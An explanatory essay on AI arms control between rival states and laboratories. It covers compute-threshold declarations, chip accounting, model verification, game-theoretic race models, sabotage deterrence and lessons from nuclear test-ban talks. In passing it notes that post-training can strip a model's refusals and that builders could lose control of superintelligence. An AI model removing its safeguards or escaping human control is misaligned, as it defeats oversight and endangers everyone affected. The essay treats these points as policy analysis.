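# Which AI systems must be disclosed or verified for arms control between rival states and laboratories to hold

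## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Arms control for artificial intelligence is the idea that rival governments or companies could agree to limit or report some of their AI work because each gains if the other does the same. The idea comes from the nuclear age. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote the most widely used definition of arms control in 1961, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They started from the observation that military rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, spending less on the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control in this sense need not mean fewer arms, as *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, states explicitly, and it can include agreements that only require reporting.

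As of December 2026, the United States and China have no verified limit on AI. In September, however, they agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

### Two states and one rule

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a case that raises most of the difficulties, in which the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a set size in advance and to conduct these runs only under monitoring. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Its size, called training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses, and the size above which the agreement applies is called a compute threshold. Both countries may still build whatever they like, but each gets warning of the other's large training runs. Daley considers this agreement weaker than a cap on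 capability but still useful.

Suppose Beijing declares three runs in a year. Washington then needs to find out whether those runs were what Beijing said they were, and whether there was a fourth. To check the declared runs, it might ask how many chips were used, how they were connected, how busy they were, and what program they were running. To detect a fourth, it needs an inventory of China's AI chips, so that missing chip-hours show up, and some way to look for undeclared data centres. Beijing asks the same of Washington. The records that would satisfy either side also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie, so a government may refuse to hand them over.

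Timing matters as much as access. If inspectors discover the fourth run after the model exists and its owner has copied it, it is too late to act. Arms controllers call the underlying danger "breakout", which means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond.

The usual reason given for either side to want this deal is strategic stability, a term that has long been used loosely. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) lists three meanings. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or build more of them, and the broadest is a generally peaceful world. He prefers a narrow meaning based on Schelling's "reciprocal fear of surprise attack," in which one state strikes, or builds more weapons, because it fears the other is about to strike. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American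 planners had studied a first strike, which Acton considers one reason Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. A lead in AI might speed up development of the next, better system, so a small gap could widen quickly. A state that fears its rival is about to pull far ahead may try to stop it by hostile means, or rush its own work and take risks it would otherwise avoid. Strategic stability for AI is therefore a condition in which no rival gains by striking first, racing to break an agreement, or acting on fear of a hidden lead. This definition is wider than Acton's and the one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), which ties the term to the outbreak and escalation of war. In all three, instability comes from fear of what the other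 side may be doing out of sight.

The bargain works only if both sides doubt that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and inspectors cannot create that doubt. A leading state that expects such a monopoly would lose its chance at one by giving warning. Daley assumes that both sides have this doubt but says he has not shown it.

### Telling, checking and reassuring

In Daley's case, publishing a list of training runs would be transparency, which means giving a rival or the public information about one's AI systems, whether or not anyone can check it. If inspectors compared the list with chip records, that would be verification. A direct line between the two capitals for AI accidents would be a confidence-building measure.

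Verification requires a rule against which to check a party's conduct. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) described verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Another United Nations overview divides the work into monitoring, technical analysis, and a judgement about compliance. That judgement is never purely technical, and the 2007 panel left ultimate responsibility for it with states. Monitoring may rely on access that the other side grants, or on national technical means, which are tools such as satellites that a state can use without the other side's permission.

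Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce misunderstanding. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) traces them through the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities voluntarily. A hotline lets governments ask what is happening before they react, which is useful even when neither believes anything the other declares, but it cannot show that a declared number is true.

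*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) notes that "confidence-building measure" has no universally accepted definition. It describes a typology that counts data exchanges and even verification agreements as "capability-based" measures, alongside "behaviour-based" ones such as hotlines. A narrower definition, a voluntary step that reduces misreading without limiting capabilities, is more useful for comparing options because it separates hotlines from inspection regimes.

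### How a model is made and used

A rule needs something to attach to, and a model offers different things at different stages of its life.

Developers install specialised AI chips by the thousand in data centres, which need a great deal of power and cooling. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). An inspector can count chips and, in principle, follow each new one from the factory to the building where it will run.

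The developer then gathers data, writes training code, and starts the main training run. The chips process the data in small batches, and after each batch the program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that its predictions improve. At the frontier, meaning at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, training occupies thousands of chips for months, a scale that outsiders can notice.

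Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or on tasks that people or programs grade, so that it follows instructions, works through long problems, and refuses some requests. Someone else can later use the same techniques to remove the refusals. Post-training can need far less computing power than the main run, so a threshold set for large runs may miss it.

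Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, and if the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is called open-weight. Running a trained model is called inference. Running a single copy needs a small fraction of the chips used in training, but a service with millions of users may need a great many. Daley points out that letting a model reason for longer during inference can add new capabilities without another training run.

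AI models are much easier to copy than missiles. A second missile costs about as much as the first, but a second copy of a model costs almost nothing and needs no factory that could be photographed. Until training ends, a rule can apply to buildings, power lines and chips. Afterwards it has to apply to the file containing the model's weights, and any rule about how people use the model has to cover every copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving one data centre, combined with close monitoring of that data centre. This would not help with a model whose weights are already public.

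### Six things a duty can cover

1. Chips and data centres. A state could have to show that exported chips are where their buyer says they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that times a chip's reply to trusted servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply sets a maximum distance.
2. Training runs. Daley's advance declaration is one example. A stricter rule would make developers obtain permission before they start.
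3. Finished models. A developer could have to test a frontier model for the help it gives in making weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. This example comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.
4. Deployed uses. The company that runs a model could have to filter certain requests and screen the answers for as long as the service operates.
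5. Developers and their research. Inspectors could review training runs for forbidden new methods and keep logs of training data, two measures that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers. They address a particular way to cheat, in which a team does restricted research on a small secret cluster and then brings the result to a large monitored one for the expensive training.
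6. Military systems. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz offers this as an example of shared interest in avoiding accidental war. The agreement concerns how a military uses AI, whatever the size of the model.

Published proposals cover some items on this list more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the measures in eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations and four require approval before training, but only two would license developers or users, and only two would monitor where AI researchers work. Their paper deals with agreements that rely on hardware control, so their choice of proposals explains some of the imbalance. Still, chips are easier to count than ideas, and how easily something can be checked does not determine how dangerous it is.

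Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for AI inside weapons and other mobile devices face severe political obstacles.

### Counting chips and examining models

Chip-level checks determine how many chips there are, where they are, and how heavily they are used. Model-level checks determine what a model is, what it can do, and what data its developer trained it on. Baker and colleagues describe a large gap between locating a data centre and knowing what it is used for, since the same building can serve a chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency.

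Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by its neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites that example and finds no comparable measurement for AI that experts would generally accept as evidence of a harmful outcome before it happens.

Even a good capability test is not enough on its own. Verifiers must also confirm that the tested model is the one in use, by comparing the weights and code from the test with those in deployment. Post-training can still change the model a week later. A model's behaviour is also a poor guide to how it was trained. If it helps with a dangerous request, Baker and colleagues observe, the developer's safeguards may have been too weak, or somebody may have trained them away. Distinguishing these two explanations requires the training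 record.

Neither kind of check can replace the other. Inspectors can't test a model they have never heard of, and finding such models depends on accounting for the chips that could have trained them. But even a perfect chip count doesn't show whether the chips trained a weather model or a system that designs pathogens. Chip counts also become less useful as training methods improve, because the same number of operations then yields a more capable model.

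### Rival laboratories and rival states

Two rival AI companies in the same country are subject to the same government. A regulator can demand their records, and a court can punish a false statement or enforce a contract. Employees can report violations to an authority. The companies often share customers, who can compare their products and insist on an outside audit before buying. A voluntary pledge is still not binding in itself, but someone outside the companies could make it binding.

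States have no such authority above them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, can report apparent cheating to the UN Security Council, but enforcement is then up to governments. A state can also cheat far more effectively than a company, because it has intelligence services, secret sites, and the power to silence witnesses. Scher and Thiergart design their checks for cheating by states, and note that many of the same tools would work for domestic regulation. They add that if American export controls and security around model weights kept the most advanced AI systems inside the United States, domestic law could govern them for a while without a treaty.

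Most realistic agreements would combine both relationships. In Daley's case, national law obliges laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat checks them. The weak point is where the two levels meet, because the government that polices a laboratory under the treaty may itself want the laboratory's work hidden. An American and a Chinese laboratory that made promises to each other would face the same problem, since neither could sue the other in a court that both governments would obey.

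### Three open questions

The question is which AI systems the checks must cover. An agreement that excludes inference, internal research models or military systems may miss what a rival fears most, but each addition requires the parties to grant more access.

A frontier-only rule covers only frontier models or the largest training runs. Is such a rule enough? Baker and colleagues confine themselves to large-scale computing partly because verifying smaller activities would require more precise methods and could extend inspections to consumer hardware. They concede it is unclear whether a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

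The options range from a hotline that governments could set up in weeks to monitoring hardware that engineers have yet to build. How they compare depends on which violations each would catch, how soon, and what a state would have to reveal.

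## What theory says about how much rivals can reveal

Arms races are expensive and often leave rivals about where they started. Both sides would gain by agreeing to avoid the race, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns things that would help someone attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state can always show that it is keeping its word by letting its rival inspect.

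### Enough access to catch cheating, too little to help an attack

Coe and Vaynman model this as a game between a state that might arm and a state that might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either takes a costly action (war, limited strikes, sanctions, or an arms build-up of its own) or offers to settle their dispute. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors, and then whether to invest secretly in weapons, an effort that may fail that round. The monitoring state then receives a signal that never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses secret arming, though less often when monitors have access.

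Under a deal, the monitoring state offers better terms than it otherwise would and withdraws them if it catches the other side arming. Monitors must have a good enough chance of catching a cheat that secret arming isn't worth the risk, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a security requirement that the monitoring state not learn so much from its access that it would rather attack, or build more weapons, than keep the deal.

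Sometimes a state can already learn enough from its satellites and spies for the two sides to agree without inspections. Otherwise, whether they can agree depends on how quickly a state's security falls as it gives its rival more access. If access did not reduce security at all, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the forbidden weapon and however slow the response to it. The two sides could then monitor each other perfectly, so a violation would play out exactly as it would have without a deal, and until then both would save what they would have spent on the race. So on this theory the temptation to cheat never rules out an agreement by itself. Agreements fail when no level of access is both high enough to reassure one side and low enough to keep the other secure.

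Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, and the United States invaded in 2003 to end programmes that no longer existed.

The trade-off is steeper when what inspectors need to see is in the same building as other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production takes a few large plants that work slowly, but bombs could be made quickly and on a small scale at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit all of them.

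The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* shows that a state will keep monitors out even when everyone knows it is arming, because keeping them out protects its position in a war. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Under the model's assumptions, a rival finds out at once when secret arming succeeds and can respond. But a laboratory that finishes a powerful AI model can use it internally and tell nobody, so monitors of an AI agreement would have to catch more of the cheating before it succeeds.

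### A worked example

Two inequalities capture the core of the argument, at the price of heavy simplification. Let *a* be the level of access. The inspected state keeps the deal if p(a) × L ≥ G, where p(a) is the chance that monitors catch a violation, L is what the state loses if they do, and G is what it gains by cheating. It accepts the inspections if S(a) ≤ B, where S(a) is the harm that access does to its security and B is what the deal is worth to it. An agreement needs at least one level of access that satisfies both. (Coe and Vaynman's real security condition is about the monitoring state's temptation to exploit what it learns. Here S(a) folds that danger into a single cost.)

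Suppose L is 100 and B is 30, in arbitrary units, and the parties are considering three levels of access. All the numbers are invented.

| Access | p | p × L | S under a narrow rule | S under a wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip counts and power records | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Inspectors examine what the chips are running | 0.8 | 80 | 35 | 60 |

If a narrow rule covers only large training runs and G is 40, satellites don't deter cheating, since 20 is less than 40. Inspectors who examine the programs would deter it, but they would reduce the state's security by 35, so the state would rather have no deal. Chip counts and power records deter cheating and keep the deal acceptable to the state.

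If the rule also covers inference and internal research, a state gains less from cheating, because after training a model in secret it would have to break the rule again to run it on many chips. Suppose G falls to 25. Monitors now also need records from data centres that serve intelligence agencies and paying customers, so S rises to the figures in the last column. Chip counts would still deter cheating, but their S of 35 exceeds the value of the deal. Satellites have an S of zero but fall just short of deterring cheating, at 20 against a G of 25. The deal is therefore no longer possible, even though cheating is less tempting.

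If wider coverage cut G to 15, satellites alone would be enough. If the wider deal were worth 40 to each side, chip counts would work again. The example also holds p fixed, which favors the wider deal because small inference clusters are harder to spot than large training runs. Whether to add a class of systems to an agreement depends on how G, S, B and p all change, and nobody has measured any of them well for AI.

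### Where AI systems fall

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two features of a technology that make the trade-off mild or severe. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Monitors need more access when it is low. The second is integration, or how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. When integration is high, the same access reveals more information unrelated to the agreement.

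Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapon technologies on both features and compared the results with the history of attempts to limit them. Long-range missiles since the 1970s are easy to distinguish and have few uses, and the superpowers reached agreements on them. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but separate from most other activity. States could therefore tolerate intrusive inspections, because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of the armed forces. Warships and aircraft are easy to distinguish but widely used, and agreements on them relied on national intelligence or tightly limited access. Almost every attempt at agreement failed for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons, a category Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

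The list of 24 does not include AI. It leaves out components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors, so placing AI on it means extrapolating. An AI agreement also may not need to separate military from civilian work. Daley's reference case requires checking only whether a training run is above a certain size, which is easier to see than whether the work is military or civilian.

Training clusters do best on that test because of their size. The problem is that they integrate commercial and government work. Daley places them somewhere between missile silos, which stand alone, and biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. The mixture of work inside a cluster makes it most like a warship, and suggests narrow access rather than free-ranging inspection.

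A finished model is worse on both features. The same weights can serve a hospital or a weapons designer, users can quickly switch from one purpose to the other, and thousands of companies may depend on the model. Military software is even harder to open to a rival. Inspectors may easily recognize the missile that carries it, but they can't see from outside what the code does, and if they read the code, they learn how to defeat the missile.

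In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe put AI as a whole in the dead zone. They reject an AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspectors would need algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which no government would hand over. They suggest instead making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Leading states and companies could agree to run military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or to give it technical markers that civilian systems lack. Policy has made military and civilian technology easier to tell apart before. American and Soviet missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites in the 1960s. The sites became easy to tell apart when the military moved its missiles into hardened underground silos to protect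 them, since the space agencies stayed above ground.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same two features to argue that a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, could hold, though they agree that a treaty on AI in general would fail. They argue that an attempt to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, and that no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. A state could also limit what inspectors learn by keeping those data centres separate from the chips that run its military AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that the argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

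Much of this disagreement arises because Vaynman and Volpe rate a technology, while Katzke and Futerman rate a construction project. Katzke and Futerman have the better case on visibility, but they reach their conclusion on integration too quickly. The largest clusters also do ordinary commercial work, and an inspector would see that work too unless the owner had separated it beforehand.

### Better monitoring is also better spying

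Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains why better instruments may not settle how much rivals can reveal. Instruments that work without the other side's permission help, because a satellite that already photographs a base exposes nothing new when a treaty starts to rely on the pictures. Technology that helps cheaters hide makes verification harder, because monitors then need more access to reach the same confidence.

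Instruments that need the inspected state's permission are the difficult case. That state wants what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning proof of what the instrument can collect and what it did collect. A camera that works only at a fixed, coarse resolution would offer control, but the monitoring state may have to show how the camera works to demonstrate it, and it may not want to. The inspected state's suspicion is reasonable, since American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. Some exposure is unavoidable with any instrument, because a list of bases to inspect is also a list of targets.

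Daley extends this to AI, where the tools for drawing inferences from limited data are improving fast. A series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival can combine both with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and can store everything until it has better software. The inspected state therefore has to guess what future systems could infer from its data.

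He argues that this creates a feedback loop. A state that fears spying withholds data, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more certainty, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did over underground explosions. More certainty requires more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better analysis catches more cheating but also extracts more secrets, so a stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

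Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability". A monitoring channel is filterable if the answer to the compliance question can be separated from all other information, and if the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore the other information is not enough. He wants technical teams to test channels by asking many questions in a row and combining the answers with outside data to see what leaks. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but Daley regards success against a hostile state as conjecture. He expects filterability to slow the loop but not break it.

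If he is right, the requirement favours some rules over others. Engineers might be able to isolate a yes-or-no answer to whether a cluster ran a training job above the limit, but not to whether a laboratory is doing dangerous research, because the evidence for that answer is the research itself.

### Does knowing a rival's progress calm a race?

Information can make restraint possible, but it can also make a race worse, even when it is accurate and costs nothing to obtain.

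*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A successful AI is worth 1 to its builder, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

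With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve, or about 42 percent, if everything is public. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close. Its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

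This result doesn't deserve its reputation as a general warning against openness, because openness can lower the risk under other assumptions. With half the enmity and μ set to 1, the same formulas give a risk of 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when everything is public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model of two states, a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much luck matters. A state with a lead of 0.5 in its final score wins 62 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and 95 percent at *m* = 6. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. When luck matters, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, and states that learn they are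 far apart compete less. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier at about *m* = 6. The added risk can be tiny, since at the extreme where the stronger side always wins, the formulas from the earlier model put both risks in that example at about 49.5 percent.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss fit the pattern, though they were chosen as illustrations. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build more. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four, so accurate information would have revealed a wide gap and calmed the race. In the satellite race, information had the effect of speeding up the competition. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 was public and showed that the two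 sides were close. Washington had given its own programme low priority, but it had a satellite up within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

Nobody knows what *m* is for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. AI fits that description if bigger training runs reliably give better models. News of progress does the most harm when that is true and the rivals are close and hostile. Two contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues have a similar disagreement. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it already leads companies to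 neglect safety and security.

A laboratory can also reveal its progress without meaning to. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public so that others can fix the affected software. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so even if the warning contains nothing about the laboratory's progress, a rival may take it as a sign that it has fallen behind, and speed up. In the model, advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this and withhold warnings more often.

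For example, suppose 60 percent of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory giving the warning is at least 50 percent likely to be advanced. Suppose also that a chase lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and any other laboratory's by 1, while giving a warning adds 3.5. In Ding's equilibrium, the rival then speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning to 5.25, laboratories issue 50 percent more warnings, and the rival speeds up after three-quarters of them. In both cases, the rival believes after a warning that the laboratory is 50 percent likely to be advanced, so an observer who studied only the published warnings would miss the escalation.

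Ding finds that when a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident even though they speed up the race. Adding a limited confidential channel to public warnings also makes the rival less likely to react to each public warning.

The players in these models learn about each other and then act without any agreement, so the models are evidence only about transparency by itself. They are a stronger argument against close rivals publishing capability scores than against checking whether each has kept to a limit, because a monitor who reports only that a run was below the limit tells the rival little about who is ahead.

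### If neither side really wants to race

How good verification must be depends on what a state would gain by racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so only a strong threat of punishment keeps it from cheating. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

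They reach this conclusion by accepting the premises of people who want America to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that racing then invites a preventive attack from a rival that expects to lose. It also raises the chance that the builders lose control of the system. If the builders keep control, a handful of people would hold enough power to end democracy at home. A state that considers all three dangers would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

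In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the result depends on the lone racer's low payoff. If that payoff were 9, the required confidence would rise to one in two. Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state does better by racing however confident it is that its rival will hold back.

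Katzke and Futerman give an example that is awkward for their own argument. If the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) depends on a similar judgement about the stakes. In its model, governments choose between pausing and racing at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Loss of control harms both the developer and its rival, and that harm can exceed the benefit of winning safely.

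The trust dilemma requires the least visibility of these theories. If the danger lies in a few enormous projects, a rival needs to see only those, and satellites might show most of what it needs to see. This is the best theoretical case for a frontier-only rule, but it depends on the advantage arriving suddenly and from the largest projects. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that, for systems short of superintelligence, power could come instead from many good models spread through an army and an economy. In that case, a rival could follow the rule and still pull ahead.

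### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain the AI race without mutual trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If a state saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance, it would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Because each side would expect this, neither would make the bid.

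In Coe and Vaynman's theory, states refuse inspections because a rival could learn where their facilities are and how to damage them. Under the proposal, that same knowledge is meant to keep the peace. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists this kind of deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival. But he points out that the American AI industry is large, has many spare parts, and belongs mostly to private companies, so making it vulnerable enough would be hard physically and harder politically. It would also conflict with protecting the same data centres against theft and attack.

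Mueller also sees problems with the attacks themselves. The victim of a small covert attack may not know who did it, so the threat of retaliation does little to deter one. A country that is losing might accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for worse damage to the leader's. Limited attacks can also grow into wars, the first danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. James Fearon, in the same volume, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or block its missiles, so no rival would need to take such risks to stop it. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, and that a mistaken belief that a decisive attack is coming could start a war as easily as a correct one.

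Deterrence by sabotage would also require rivals to see more than the trust dilemma requires. A rival would have to be able to see and reach large data centres. To avoid striking the wrong target, it would also need to know what the leading laboratories are training and how far their internal research has come, which is the information they guard most closely. It would have to learn this before the owner copied the weights to a second site.

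## What past arms control agreements verified

Coe and Vaynman argue that agreements fail when no level of access suits both sides. If they are right, we would expect past negotiators to have sometimes saved a deal by leaving out whatever they could not check with access both sides would accept. In 1963, for example, they left underground nuclear tests out of the test ban for this reason.

### Three inspections or seven

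In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to plan how to detect secret nuclear tests. Explosions in the air and the sea were fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder because their seismic waves can look like an earthquake's, and the scientists had data from only one fully contained test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that two American physicists calculated that catching 90 percent of explosions down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170, which was supposed to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side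 at 100.

The governments then argued for years over the number of visits. The standard American figure was 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and a year later offered two or three. TIME's *World test ban chronology* dates the American demand for seven to February 1963, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

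Science alone could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose the Soviet Union hid ten tests in a year among 90 earthquakes that looked the same, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test when they reached one. The chance of exposing at least one test would be about 27 percent with three inspections, 53 percent with seven and 90 percent with twenty. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first. But no seismologist could say whether a 27 or 53 percent chance was enough to deter Khrushchev, or how much a few undetected tests would matter.

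Both sides also knew that inspectors would see more than evidence of nuclear tests. President Eisenhower's government had hoped that inspections would open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that on 15 July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. Three weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they needed no inspectors.

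After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, testing moved underground. Six countries, not all of them parties to the treaty, carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network planned in Geneva. The treaty did a great deal of good by ending the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout from them, but it did very little to slow the development of new weapons.

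Verification was not the only reason for the gap. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States needed tests in every environment to keep its lead. A complete ban would probably have met military opposition even with better monitoring, so it is unclear from this case which obstacle mattered more.

### Adequate for whom?

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, treats judging another state's compliance as a political problem in its own right. She finds that governments agree on verification when the main players at home and abroad want the accord and believe that workable checks won't be too burdensome. Talks fail partly because adversarial inspection gives each side more reason to cheat or spy, and partly because opponents of any serious limit deliberately make the real difficulties worse. Her history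 ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not an American priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

Knowing an instrument's detection limits and false alarm rate narrows the range of reasonable opinion about what it can verify, but someone must still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Under the traditional American standard, which New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* calls the Baker-Nitze test, monitors must be able to detect militarily significant cheating in time for a response. The test doesn't require certainty or define what counts as significant. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, instead accepted some risk in a test ban's inspection terms because he thought the United States would be in more danger without the ban.

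Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always point to a way of cheating. One was to explode a bomb inside a huge underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. Daley notes that the technique was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as fatal to a ban. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, describe the same tactic in the test-ban negotiations of 1982 to 1990 and conclude that several American administrations simply did not want to stop developing new warheads.

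A demand for stricter checks can also be sincere. NIPP (2021) argued that a treaty covering China and small, mobile nuclear weapons would need a higher standard than earlier treaties on large missiles, which is reasonable because small weapons are easier to hide. A limit on AI training would similarly require deciding how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to find, how likely they must be to find it, and how soon. Engineers can estimate how well a given system would perform on these measures, but they can't determine what performance is good enough.

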